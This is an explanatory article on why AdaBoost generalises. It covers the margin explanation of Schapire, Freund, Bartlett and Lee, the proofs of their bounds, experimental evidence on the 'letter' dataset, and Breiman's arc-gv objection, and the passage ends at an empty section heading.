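# Do margins explain why boosting generalises? The dispute over AdaBoost

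## What AdaBoost does and what needs explaining

Boosting is a machine learning technique that combines many inaccurate classifiers into an accurate one. It began as a theoretical question in the late 1980s, when Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether every algorithm that barely beats guessing could be turned into one with an error as small as desired. Robert Schapire proved in 1989 that it could. In 1995 he and Yoav Freund introduced AdaBoost (short for "adaptive boosting"), which removed many of the practical difficulties of earlier boosting algorithms. They received the 2003 Gödel Prize for it. Descendants such as XGBoost and LightGBM are still widely used on tabular data.

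AdaBoost often keeps improving on new data long after it has fitted its training data perfectly, although the learning theory of the mid-1990s gave reason to expect it to get worse. In 1998 Schapire, Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee proposed an explanation based on margins, which measure how decisively the vote goes on each training example. The statistician Leo Breiman soon built a variant of AdaBoost that had larger margins but did worse on new data, and the argument has continued since.

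### Base classifiers, votes and errors

Suppose the task is to label emails as spam (+1) or not spam (−1). A learning algorithm takes n correctly labelled training examples and produces a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to any email. The classifier's training error is the fraction of the training examples it gets wrong. Its generalisation error, which is what matters in use, is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. Experimenters can't observe this probability directly, so they hold back some labelled examples and report the error on those, called the test error. A classifier overfits when it does well on the training examples by fitting accidents of the sample, but does badly on new ones.

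Boosting starts from a class H of simple rules, the base classifiers. The simplest common choice is the decision stump, a decision tree with a single test and two leaves. For example, a stump might predict spam if a message contains a certain word and not spam otherwise. A voting classifier gives each of several base classifiers a weight, with the weights summing to one, and predicts the label with more total weight.

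Learning theory usually measures how flexible a class of rules is by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), written d. This is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, stumps that test a single number and predict + on one side of a threshold and − on the other have d = 2, because they can label any two distinct points in all four ways but cannot give three points in a row the labels +, −, +. A class with a small d has little ability to fit chance patterns in the training data, so low training error from such a class is good evidence of low generalisation error.

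### The algorithm, with six points

AdaBoost keeps a weight on each of the n training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is +1 or −1, and updates the weights every round. Every weight starts at $D_1(i) = 1/n$. Each round t has four steps.

1. A weak learner, which is any procedure for finding a base classifier that beats guessing, takes the weighted examples and returns a base classifier $h_t$ from H.
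2. AdaBoost adds up the weights of the examples that $h_t$ gets wrong. This sum is the weighted error $\varepsilon_t$.
3. It gives $h_t$ the voting weight $\alpha_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$, which is larger the smaller the error.
4. It multiplies the weight of each wrongly labelled example by $e^{\alpha_t}$ and of each correctly labelled one by $e^{-\alpha_t}$, then rescales so that the weights again sum to one.

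After T rounds, AdaBoost predicts the sign of $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)$. Dividing all the $\alpha_t$ by their total makes them sum to one and does not change any prediction.

No single stump correctly classifies six points at x = 1 to 6 with labels +, +, −, −, +, −. In round 1 every weight is 1/6, and the best stump predicts + below 2.5 and − above. It misclassifies only point 5, so $\varepsilon_1 = 1/6$ and $\alpha_1 = \tfrac12 \ln 5 \approx 0.80$. The update raises the weight of point 5 to 1/2 and lowers each of the others to 1/10, which gives the first stump a weighted error of exactly 1/2. Every update does the same to the latest base classifier, so the weak learner has to choose a different one in the next round.

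In round 2 the best stump predicts + below 5.5 and − above. It misclassifies points 3 and 4, with a weighted error of 0.2 and a voting weight of 0.69. The first stump has a larger voting weight, so the combined classifier still misclassifies point 5. In round 3 the best stump predicts + above 4.5 and − below. It misclassifies points 1, 2 and 6, half of the data, but those points now have little weight, so its weighted error is 3/16 and its voting weight is 0.73.

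| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| Weight in round 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Weight in round 2 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Weight in round 3 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 | 5/16 | 1/16 |
| Sum of votes after round 3 | +0.76 | +0.76 | −0.84 | −0.84 | +0.62 | −0.76 |

All six signs are now right, because at most one stump misclassifies each point and no stump has enough weight to outvote the other two. AdaBoost has no rule that makes it stop here. If it continues, it picks the first stump again in round 4, the vote misclassifies point 5, and round 5 corrects the error.

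How fast the training error falls depends on the advantage γ, which is one half minus a base classifier's weighted error. (Several papers call twice this quantity the "edge".) If every round has an advantage of at least γ, the training error after T rounds is at most $e^{-2\gamma^2 T}$. With n training examples, the training error is a multiple of 1/n, so it must be zero once this bound drops below 1/n, which happens after about $\ln(n)/(2\gamma^2)$ rounds.

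### A bound that grows with every round

Low training error is weak evidence that a vote will generalise if the vote is flexible enough to fit any labels, and a vote can be far more flexible than the classifiers it combines. Da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, quantified the difference for decision stumps. With p features, the VC dimension of stumps grows only like log p. They also considered sets of points on which some stump has an advantage of at least γ for every choice of labels and weights, so that a vote over stumps can fit every labelling. Up to logarithmic factors, the size of the largest such set grows like the square root of p, as long as p is below roughly 1/γ².

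Freund and Schapire had this kind of growth in mind when they published the first analysis of AdaBoost's generalisation error in 1997. They bounded the VC dimension of all votes over T base classifiers by roughly T times d and applied the standard theory to it. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, gave the result in this form: with high probability,

$$\text{generalisation error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{Td}{n}}\right),$$

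where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Leave out the constants and logarithms as well, and take d = 10 and n = 10,000. The second term is then 0.07 after 5 rounds and 1 after 1000 rounds. A limit of 1 on an error rate is vacuous, since no error rate can exceed it.

A rising upper bound allows the generalisation error to rise but does not force it to. Still, the natural reading of the bound is that AdaBoost should improve while the training error is falling and get worse afterwards, when only the second term changes. The bound was the best theory available, it agreed with the rule of thumb that the simpler of two equally good explanations is safer, and nothing in it justified continuing after the training error had reached zero.

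### The "letter" experiment

The best-known evidence against that reading comes from the "letter" dataset, where the task is to recognise which of the 26 letters a character is. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, ran AdaBoost on it with C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees, as the weak learner. These trees are much larger than stumps. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, the combined classifier made no mistakes on the training set and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1000 rounds, it contained more than two million tree nodes, but its test error had fallen to 3.1%.

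The thousand-tree vote is about 200 times the size of the five-tree vote and fits the training data equally well, yet it makes well under half as many mistakes on new data. Schapire and colleagues credit Harris Drucker and Corinna Cortes with first observing this pattern, and Ross Quinlan and Breiman with later observations. The pattern is common but not universal, since AdaBoost does overfit on some data, particularly small or noisy sets. An explanation therefore has to account for the cases where hundreds of extra rounds help or do no harm, and ideally it should also make it possible to predict when they will hurt.

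### Margins

Training error records only whether the vote came out right. The margin also records by how much. On an example (x, y) it is the share of the voting weight on the correct label minus the share on the wrong one. If $a_t = \alpha_t/(\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_T)$ is the share that belongs to $h_t$, the margin is

$$y\,\big(a_1h_1(x)+\dots+a_Th_T(x)\big),$$

which lies between −1 and 1 and is positive exactly when the vote is correct. With more than two classes, as in "letter", one subtracts the largest weight that any single wrong label receives.

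In the six-point example, the voting weights add up to 2.23. Points 1, 2 and 6 have a margin of 0.34, points 3 and 4 have 0.38, and point 5 has the minimum margin, 0.28. If each of the three stumps instead gets a weight of one third, the predictions are still perfect, but every point has a margin of exactly 1/3. The minimum margin rises from 0.28 to 0.33, while the margins of the other five points fall slightly. Which vote has the "larger margins" therefore depends on whether one looks at the minimum margin or the margin distribution, which gives the fraction of training examples with margin at most θ for every level θ.

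A vote can also classify every training point correctly with only tiny margins. Schapire and colleagues constructed an extreme case from rules that predict one label at a single point and the opposite label everywhere else, together with the two rules that always predict the same label. These rules can label three points in every possible way but cannot split four points two against two, so the class has a VC dimension of only 3. Yet for any n training points, however labelled, a vote over 2n of these rules gets every one right. Such a vote memorises the data, so nobody should expect it to do well on new points. The problem shows in its margins, which are all just 1/n.

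On "letter" the margins went on changing after the training error had stopped. Schapire, in *Boosting*, a set of lecture slides, sets the figures side by side:

| Rounds | 5 | 100 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Test error | 8.4% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Training examples with margin at most 0.5 | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum margin | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Nearly all of the improvement in test error and nearly all of the increase in the minimum margin came between rounds 5 and 100. This suggests that the two are related, but three columns from one dataset are weak evidence on their own.

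### Three things "explain" can mean

Whether margins explain boosting depends a good deal on what one wants from an explanation, and people in this dispute have wanted at least three different things.

One is a guarantee that does not get worse with more rounds. Schapire and colleagues supplied one in 1998, a margin bound in which the number of rounds does not appear, and later authors have tightened it. For AdaBoost itself the worst case is now known up to constant factors. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, proved that if the weak learner always achieves an advantage of at least γ, then after $\ln(n)/\gamma^2$ rounds or more the generalisation error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

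$$\frac{\ln m}{m} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where m stands for $n\gamma^2/d$, which grows with the sample and the advantage and shrinks as the base classifiers become more complex. Earlier work had already exhibited cases, over a wide range of n, d and γ, where AdaBoost does this badly. The 1997 bound is still a correct theorem, but its growth with T came from the method of proof. The condition on γ matters, however. In practice the weighted errors tend to creep up towards one half as the rounds go by, and the guarantee weakens as γ shrinks.

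A guarantee about a classifier's error can be true and still not help in choosing between classifiers. Suppose one classifier has a proved limit of 40% and an actual error of 5%, and another has a limit of 30% and an actual error of 8%. Both limits hold, but the classifier with the lower limit has the higher error. The claim that margins predict which of two classifiers will do better on new data is therefore separate from any theorem, and experiments can refute it. Schapire and colleagues made a version of this claim in 1998. They called their bounds too loose for practical quantitative predictions, but reported that having fewer training examples with small margins correlated well with lower test error. Testing such a claim requires specifying which feature of the margins is the predictor, since different features can favour different classifiers. In the six-point example, the minimum margin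 is larger with the equal weights and the average margin is larger with AdaBoost's.

On the most demanding reading, the margins account is a causal claim that raising the margins while keeping everything else the same lowers the test error. Reyzin and Schapire (2006) put it this way in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, writing that "when all other factors are equal, higher margins result in lower error". The other factors they meant were the size of the training sample and the complexity of the base classifiers. The "letter" run cannot test this claim, because between rounds 5 and 100 the margins grew while 95 new trees, each grown on a different weighting of the data, joined the vote, and either change could have lowered the error. A clean test is hard to arrange because an algorithm can raise the margins only by choosing different base classifiers or by weighting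 the same ones differently, and either change may affect the test error in ways unrelated to margins.

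## The margin explanation of 1998

In 1998, Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee proved two theorems about margins. The first limits the generalisation error of any voting classifier that has large margins on its training data, however many base classifiers it combines. The second shows that AdaBoost produces large margins as long as its base classifiers stay clearly better than random guessing. Together, the theorems offer an explanation for why 1000 trees beat five. On this account, the margins and the complexity of a single tree matter, but the number of trees does not.

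### The bound

Write the vote as $f(x) = \sum_t a_t h_t(x)$, where the weights $a_t = \alpha_t / \sum_s \alpha_s$ sum to one. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label, and the margin on an example (x, y) is y f(x). Suppose that H is finite, with |H| base classifiers, and that the n training examples are independent draws from the source of future examples. Schapire and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, every voting classifier over H satisfies

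$$\Pr_{\text{new}}[\,y f(x) \le 0\,] \;\le\; \Pr_{\text{train}}[\,y f(x) \le \theta\,] + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln n \,\ln|H|}{\theta^2 n} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

for all margin levels θ > 0 at once. The left side is the generalisation error, with a tied vote counting as an error. The fraction of training examples with margin at most θ may go by the name of the margin term, and the square root by that of the complexity term.

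Many useful classes are infinite, such as decision trees that test continuous measurements. For these, the paper gives a second version of the bound that replaces $\ln n \ln|H|$ with $d \ln^2(n/d)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$ and $n$ is at least $d$.

Neither version of the bound includes the number of rounds T or assumes that AdaBoost chose the weights. Both hold for every weighted vote over H. The size of H enters only through its logarithm, which is roughly the length of the description needed to identify one base classifier, so H can be very large without making the bound too loose.

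One can choose the level θ freely, even after seeing the data. Raising θ shrinks the complexity term but increases the fraction of training examples with margins below θ. A vote gets a good guarantee only if some θ makes both terms small, which requires nearly all training examples to have margins well above zero.

Bartlett had already proved a slightly weaker version as a special case of a result about neural networks with small weights, but the 1998 proof is simpler and more direct. Both versions of the theorem remain correct, although sharper bounds now exist. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proves a bound for finite H that is within a constant factor of the best possible over nearly the whole range of the parameters.

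### Polling the vote

The proof relies on the same fact as opinion polling. If one candidate leads by 75% to 25%, a random poll of 100 voters will almost certainly pick the right winner, whether the electorate has a thousand people or a million. In *COS 511*, student notes on Schapire's course at Princeton, Zheng (2008) describes the proof as taking a "survey" of the base classifiers.

A voting classifier gives each base classifier $h_t$ a weight $a_t$, and the weights sum to 1. Suppose we draw N base classifiers at random with replacement, picking $h_t$ with probability $a_t$ each time, and let g(x) be the plain average of their predictions. For any given x, the expected value of g(x) is f(x). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expectation, and it implies that g(x) exceeds f(x) by more than θ/2 with probability at most $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$.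 The same bound applies to the probability that g(x) falls more than θ/2 below f(x). For θ = 1/2 and N = 106, a sample size used again shortly, the bound is 3.6%.

In *COS 511*, from the next lecture of the same course, Katuna (2008) sets out the argument as a chain of comparisons that starts with the full vote's error on new examples and ends with its margins on the training examples.

1. **From the vote to the poll, on new examples.** Where the full vote errs, its margin is zero or less. The poll's margin there is then at most θ/2, except with probability $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$. The generalisation error of f is therefore at most the probability that the poll's margin on a new example is θ/2 or less, plus $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$.
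2. **From new examples to training examples, for the poll.** For one fixed g, the training examples are n independent trials, and the fraction with margin at most θ/2 falls short of the true probability by more than ε with probability at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. A guarantee for one fixed poll is not enough, because the training data determine f and hence which polls are likely. But there are at most $|H|^N$ different polls of size N. Each poll's margin is a whole number divided by N, so only N + 1 thresholds matter. The union bound, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to fail, gives a total failure probability of at most $(N+1)\,|H|^N e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$.
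3. **From the poll back to the vote, on training examples.** A training example on which f has a margin above θ has a poll margin of θ/2 or less with probability at most $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$. The fraction of training examples with small poll margins is therefore at most the margin term plus $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$.

The threshold θ/2 sits halfway between 0 and θ, so it leaves the poll the same room for error in both directions. Adding up the pieces gives

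$$\Pr_{\text{new}}[\,y f(x) \le 0\,] \;\le\; \Pr_{\text{train}}[\,y f(x) \le \theta\,] + 2e^{-N\theta^2/8} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{N(N+1)^2|H|^N}{\delta}}.$$

The best poll size N depends on θ, and the theorem has to hold for every θ, so the proof covers every poll size. It gives polls of size N a share δ/(N(N + 1)) of the allowed failure probability, and these shares add up to δ. This is where the extra factor N(N + 1) inside the logarithm comes from.

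Bigger polls are more accurate, which shrinks the exponential term, but there are more possible polls, which enlarges the square root. Choosing $N = (4/\theta^2)\ln(n/\ln|H|)$ balances the two and yields the theorem. With a million base classifiers, θ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, this gives N = 106. There are then $10^{636}$ possible polls, but at ε = 0.28 the probability that the training data are misleading about any given one is about $10^{-681}$.

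T does not appear in the bound because the required poll size depends on the margin, not on the number of classifiers in the vote. If a vote over 1000 trees has margins above 1/2, an average of about a hundred trees gives the same result on most examples. Schapire and colleagues saw this as an indirect return to Occam's razor, because the voting classifier may be complicated but lies close to a simple one. A vote with tiny margins has no such simple approximation, since a poll would need a very large N to reproduce its narrow majorities.

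When H is infinite, there are infinitely many possible polls, so the proof instead counts the ways in which a poll can label the sample. A class with VC dimension d labels n points in at most $(en/d)^d$ ways, so polls of size N produce at most $(en/d)^{dN}$ patterns. The rest of the argument still works, but the bound gains another logarithm.

A later proof does not use polls. In *COS 511*, notes on a later run of Schapire's course, Ho (2014) measures the flexibility of a class by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best member of the class correlates, on average, with random labels on the training points. The correlation of a weighted average with any labels is the weighted average of its members' correlations, so it cannot exceed the best of them, and voting therefore adds no complexity by this measure.

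Votes can still fit labels that no single base classifier can, because taking the sign of the vote turns a majority of a thousandth into a fully correct answer. Ho's notes therefore replace the count of errors with a ramp, which is 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins above θ, and falls linearly in between. The ramp's slope has size 1/θ, so it can multiply the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/θ. The resulting complexity term is $\sqrt{(d/\theta^2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$, up to logarithms, where the θ² comes from moving that factor inside the square root.

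### How loose the bound is

For large n, Schapire and colleagues approximated the complexity term by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n\,\ln|H|}{n\theta^2}},$$

and reported that this works well for θ up to 1/2, at least a million base classifiers, at least 1000 examples and δ = 0.01. A class of a million is not exotic. Stumps that test any of 5,000 measurements at any of 100 cut-offs, in either direction, already make up such a class. With |H| = 1,000,000 the approximation gives these values:

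| Margin level θ | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 1/8 | 1.28 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

If all 10,000 training examples have margins above 1/2, which is about as good as boosting gets in practice, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 32%. With ten times the data, the bound falls to 11%. If the smallest margins are just above 1/8, the bound from 10,000 examples is vacuous. Squaring the number of base classifiers in H, from a million to a million million, raises the 32% bound only to 45%, so the margin level matters far more than the size of H.

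The "letter" run that motivated the theorem lies well outside the useful range. Each tree has about 2000 nodes, hence about 1000 tests, and each test uses one of 16 features and one of 15 cut-offs. Counting only the choice of tests, ln |H| is about 1000 × ln 240, or 5,500, compared with 14 for a class of a million rules. For 16,000 training examples and θ = 1/2, the approximation then gives a complexity term of about 5, while the true error was 3.1%.

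Schapire and his co-authors acknowledged that their bounds become meaningful only when the training set has tens of thousands of examples. They called the bounds "very loose" and added that the version for infinite classes is looser still. They claimed only to explain the shape of the learning curves qualitatively. That explanation requires the bound to move in the right direction as boosting proceeds, but even if it does, the true error may move for a different reason.

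### Why AdaBoost enlarges margins

A bound that rewards large margins explains AdaBoost only if AdaBoost achieves them. For the vote after T rounds with weighted errors $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_T$, Schapire and colleagues proved that

$$\Pr_{\text{train}}[\,y f(x) \le \theta\,] \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t^{\,1-\theta}(1-\varepsilon_t)^{1+\theta}}.$$

The proof starts from the reweighting step. In each round AdaBoost divides the example weights by $Z_t = 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}$ so that they sum to one. Expanding all T updates shows that the average of $\exp(-y\sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x))$ over the training set equals the product of the $Z_t$. If an example has margin at most θ, then by the definition of the margin $y\sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)$ is at most $\theta\sum_t\alpha_t$, so $\exp(\theta\sum_t\alpha_t - y\sum_t\alpha_t h_t(x))$ is at least 1. The fraction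 of such examples therefore cannot exceed the average of this quantity over the training set, which is the product of the terms $e^{\theta\alpha_t}Z_t$. Substituting AdaBoost's formula for $\alpha_t$ gives the theorem. With θ = 0, it becomes the bound on the training error from which that error's exponential decrease follows.

If every round has an advantage of at least γ, the product is at most

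$$\left(\sqrt{(1-2\gamma)^{1-\theta}(1+2\gamma)^{1+\theta}}\right)^{T}.$$

For any θ below γ, the expression in brackets is less than 1, so the fraction of examples with margin at most θ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Like the training error, it is exactly zero once the bound drops below 1/n. For n = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, which means every base classifier has a weighted error of 40% or less, the formula guarantees the following:

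| All training margins exceed | after about |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training errors) | 450 rounds |
| 0.05 | 900 rounds |
| 0.09 | 4,250 rounds |

The guaranteed margins keep rising long after the training error reaches zero, which is the behaviour needed to explain the "letter" curve. The middle row agrees with the general rule that every margin exceeds γ/2 after $\ln(n)/\gamma^2$ rounds (here 921), which Høgsgaard used in 2026 to obtain the tight error bound for AdaBoost.

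In each round, AdaBoost gives the largest weights to the examples with the smallest margins so far, whether those margins are negative or just small. The weak learner therefore keeps focusing on examples that the combined vote classifies correctly but narrowly, even after the training error has reached zero.

The theorem guarantees that the minimum margin approaches at least γ over many rounds, but not that it reaches the largest possible value. "Boosting the Margin" mentions in a footnote that a slightly different algorithm, given γ in advance, could reach any level below 2γ. Methods such as Breiman's arc-gv, which maximise the minimum margin directly, could therefore achieve a larger one.

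A more serious limitation is that the weighted errors gradually rise, which brings each round's factor closer to 1. The product of these factors still becomes small if the errors rise slowly enough, but Schapire and his co-authors could not characterise when this happens and listed the question as open.

### The margin distribution graphs

Schapire and colleagues plotted the margin distributions after 5, 100 and 1000 rounds. For boosted trees on "letter", the margin term at θ = 1/2 fell from 7.7% at round 5 to zero at round 100, while the complexity term, for trees of similar size, stayed the same. Over the same rounds, the test error fell from 8.4% to 3.3%. Between rounds 100 and 1000, the margin distribution and the test error hardly changed. The direction and timing of these changes are as the theory requires. The similar size of the two drops is probably a coincidence, because the complexity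 term is far greater than 1.

Bagging, which Breiman had introduced earlier, trains each tree on a random resample of the training set and gives every tree an equal vote. On "letter", a vote of 1000 bagged trees had a test error of 6.6%, against 3.1% for boosting. The margin graphs for the two methods also differed. In the experiments with C4.5 trees, bagging gave as many as half of the training examples a margin of exactly 1, meaning a unanimous vote, and boosting never came near that share. Compared with bagging, boosting lowered the large margins and raised the smallest, so far fewer examples had margins close to zero.

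"Boosting the Margin" compares boosting, bagging and error-correcting output codes, a voting method that trains each base classifier on a random division of the classes into two groups. The comparison uses "letter" and two smaller datasets, "satimage" (satellite pixels to be sorted into six types of ground cover) and "vehicle" (silhouettes of four types of vehicle). With C4.5 trees, boosting and bagging both eventually classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly on every dataset, and boosting had the lower test error each time. The paper attributes the difference to boosting having fewer examples with margins near zero. Each graph comes from a single run, so the evidence is only a consistent pattern in a few cases.

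Boosting stumps instead of full trees could still cut the training error far below that of a single stump, but it did not produce large margins. Stumps have much higher weighted errors than full trees, and the theorem on AdaBoost's margins gives only a weak guarantee when those errors are high. Schapire and his co-authors presumed that the low margins did no harm because stumps are so much simpler than full trees.

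That is consistent with the bound, in which a small H can offset small margins. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because the bound is too loose to show how much simpler H must be to make up for a given loss of margin. Schapire et al. warned that margin graphs may fail to predict which of two methods generalises better when one grows larger trees than the other.

### A vote that memorises

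Tiny margins are a warning sign in the theory, and a vote that can memorise any training set shows why they should be. The vote combines the two constant rules with delta functions, each of which singles out one point.

The construction gives 2n rules one vote each. For each of the n training examples, it includes a delta function that predicts that example's label on the example itself and the opposite label everywhere else. If the sample has p positive and q negative examples, the other n rules are p copies of the rule that always predicts + and q copies of the rule that always predicts −. On a positive training example, that example's delta function votes +, those of the other p − 1 positive examples vote −, those of the q negative examples vote +, and the constant rules contribute p − q. The total is 2 in favour of +, so the margin is 2/(2n) = 1/n. On a negative example, the total is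 2 in favour of −, which gives the same margin.

On a point outside the sample, the p delta functions for positive examples vote −, the q for negative examples vote +, and the constant rules make the votes cancel exactly. The classifier therefore fits the training set perfectly but makes no prediction for any other point. Other weights would not help much, because any vote over constant rules and delta functions centred on training points gives the same label to every point outside the sample, so it can do no better there than a constant guess.

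AdaBoost would also find such a vote. Because some vote has margin 1/n on every example, under any weighting of the examples some rule in the class has an advantage of at least 1/(2n). The training error must therefore reach zero, though with 100 examples this is guaranteed only after about 92,000 rounds.

The margin bound correctly gives no guarantee here. For the equal-vote construction, the margin term is 1 when θ is at least 1/n, and the complexity term exceeds √n, ignoring constants and logarithms, when θ is smaller.

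Schapire and colleagues used the example to show that a majority vote can have complexity that none of its individual rules has. This contradicted a common intuition of the time, that voting merely smooths the rules' predictions and so should be about as good as their average or better. If that intuition were generally true, boosting would need no special explanation.

This case is not evidence for margins over the older theory, however, because the VC bound of 1997 also handles it correctly. A vote over 2n rules is far too flexible for n examples. But the margin account can also distinguish this vote from the one on "letter". Both votes are huge and fit their training data perfectly, so a measure based on size alone predicts that both will generalise badly. Their margins differ, at 1/n for this vote and above 0.5 for the one on "letter".

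### Support vector machines

Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues designed classifiers around margins before anyone applied the idea to boosting. A support vector machine maps each example to a point in a high-dimensional space and separates the two classes with the plane that leaves the largest gap. Vapnik had shown that the VC dimension of planes with a gap of at least θ is at most 1/θ² when the points lie in a ball of radius 1, whatever the number of dimensions. A voting classifier also separates the classes with a plane, if one treats the predictions $h_1(x), \dots, h_T(x)$ as the coordinates of x and the $\alpha_t$ as the plane's weights. To compute the margin, support vector machines divide by the Euclidean length of the weight vector, while boosting divides by the sum of the weights, with every coordinate between −1 and 1. Schapire and colleagues inferred that boosting suits spaces in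 which all coordinates have a similar range, and that support vector machines suit mappings that keep the Euclidean length of each example small. To handle the many dimensions, support vector machines use a computational shortcut called a kernel, while boosting relies on the weak learner to pick one coordinate at a time. A support vector machine directly maximises the minimum margin, while AdaBoost minimises a sum over all examples in which small margins weigh exponentially more.

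### What the authors claimed

Schapire and colleagues combined the two theorems to identify two conditions under which boosting can do badly. Either there are too few training examples for the complexity of the base classifiers, or the base classifiers' weighted errors grow too large too quickly. They ran experiments to dispute Breiman's rival view that boosting works chiefly by reducing variance. They conceded that their own description was incomplete, because boosting often succeeds where the theorems guarantee nothing.

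Schapire and colleagues were also more careful in 1998 than a year earlier. In the 1997 conference version, they called a reduction in the fraction of small-margin examples "a good predictor" of improvements in test error. In the journal version, they changed this to "a good correlation". They also reported that Breiman, and separately Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans, had raised the minimum margins of AdaBoost's votes and made the test error worse more often than not. They held that these results did not contradict their theorems but did show that the theory was incomplete. In the acknowledgements, they thanked Breiman for an email exchange that had made them think harder.

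Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee left open whether there is a better bound that still depends only on the margin distribution, and whether some other statistic of the training data would give a better one. They doubted that any theory could be both fully general and numerically accurate, because real data and real weak learners have structure that a general theorem ignores. They suggested looking instead for quantities that predict the generalisation error well on most datasets in practice, even without a proof.

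## Breiman's objection that larger margins gave worse test error

AdaBoost enlarges margins although it was not designed to, and the 1998 theorem guarantees only about half of the largest minimum margin that a vote can reach. If large margins explain why boosting works, an algorithm that reaches that maximum should do even better on new data. Leo Breiman built such an algorithm, arc-gv, and it did worse than AdaBoost. In *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999), he concluded that the explanation of Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee "is not complete". "Arcing" is his shorthand for "adaptive reweighting and combining", the family of methods to which AdaBoost belongs.

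### Voting as a game

Breiman treated these methods as strategies in a game. One player picks a training example and the other picks a base classifier from a finite class H. The classifier player wins a point from the example player if the classifier labels the example correctly, and otherwise loses one. Both players may choose at random. The example player's probabilities are then weights on the training examples, like AdaBoost's. The classifier player's probabilities are weights on the base classifiers that sum to one, so they define a voting classifier.

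Against a fixed vote, the classifier player's expected winnings on any example equal the margin of that example, so the example player does best to pick the one with the minimum margin. Against a fixed weighting of the examples, a base classifier with advantage γ wins 2γ on average (the weight it gets right minus the weight it gets wrong), so the classifier player picks the one with the largest advantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the best each player can guarantee is the same number:

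$$\max_{\text{votes}}\;\min_i\;\text{margin}(x_i,y_i)\;=\;\min_{\text{weightings}}\;\max_{h\in H}\;2\gamma(h)\;=\;\rho.$$

This number ρ is both the value of the game and the largest minimum margin that any vote over H can achieve. So if the weak learner can find an advantage of γ under every weighting, some vote gives every training example a margin of at least 2γ.

The six points with labels +, +, −, −, +, − are a small example. Each of the last three points gets a weight of 1/3. No stump can match their labels −, +, −, so every stump misclassifies at least one of them and has a weighted average margin of at most 1/3. No vote over stumps can therefore have a minimum margin above 1/3. The vote that weights the three stumps equally has a margin of exactly 1/3 on every point, so it is optimal and ρ = 1/3.

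Breiman wrote in terms of errors rather than margins. If a share e of the voting weight on an example goes to the wrong label, the margin is 1 − 2e, so the minimum margin over the training set is 1 minus twice his "maximum error".

### What arc-gv changes

In this picture AdaBoost finds a good strategy for the classifier player, though not necessarily the best one. Breiman designed arc-gv ("gv" for game value) to find the best one in the limit. It follows AdaBoost's steps and changes only the voting weight. Let $\gamma_t$ be the advantage of the base classifier in round t, and $\mu_t$ the minimum margin of the vote built so far. Then

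$$\alpha_t^{\text{AdaBoost}}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+2\gamma_t}{1-2\gamma_t},\qquad \alpha_t^{\text{arc-gv}}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+2\gamma_t}{1-2\gamma_t}-\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\mu_t}{1-\mu_t}.$$

The expression for AdaBoost is the usual $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$, rewritten with $\varepsilon_t = \tfrac12 - \gamma_t$.

A base classifier with a weighted error of 30% has 2γ = 0.4, and AdaBoost gives it a voting weight of 0.42 whatever the current margins are. Arc-gv gives it 0.22 if the minimum margin $\mu_t$ has reached 0.2, and only 0.06 if $\mu_t$ has reached 0.35. In effect, AdaBoost compares 2γ with zero, while arc-gv compares it with $\mu_t$. After AdaBoost updates the example weights, the latest base classifier's 2γ is zero under the new weights, while after arc-gv's update it is $\mu_t$. In the early rounds, when the vote misclassifies some training examples, $\mu_t$ is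 negative and arc-gv gives larger voting weights than AdaBoost.

Breiman proved that arc-gv's minimum margin converges to ρ, but not how quickly. In *Precise Statements of Convergence for AdaBoost and arc-gv*, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2006) showed that the number of rounds needed to come within ε of ρ grows at most like $\varepsilon^{-(3-\rho)/(1-\rho)}$. For ρ = 0.2 the exponent is 3.5, so halving the remaining gap multiplies this bound by about eleven. The bound therefore guarantees little about a run of ordinary length, and whether arc-gv gets larger margins than AdaBoost in such a run has to be measured.

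### A bound that uses only the smallest margin

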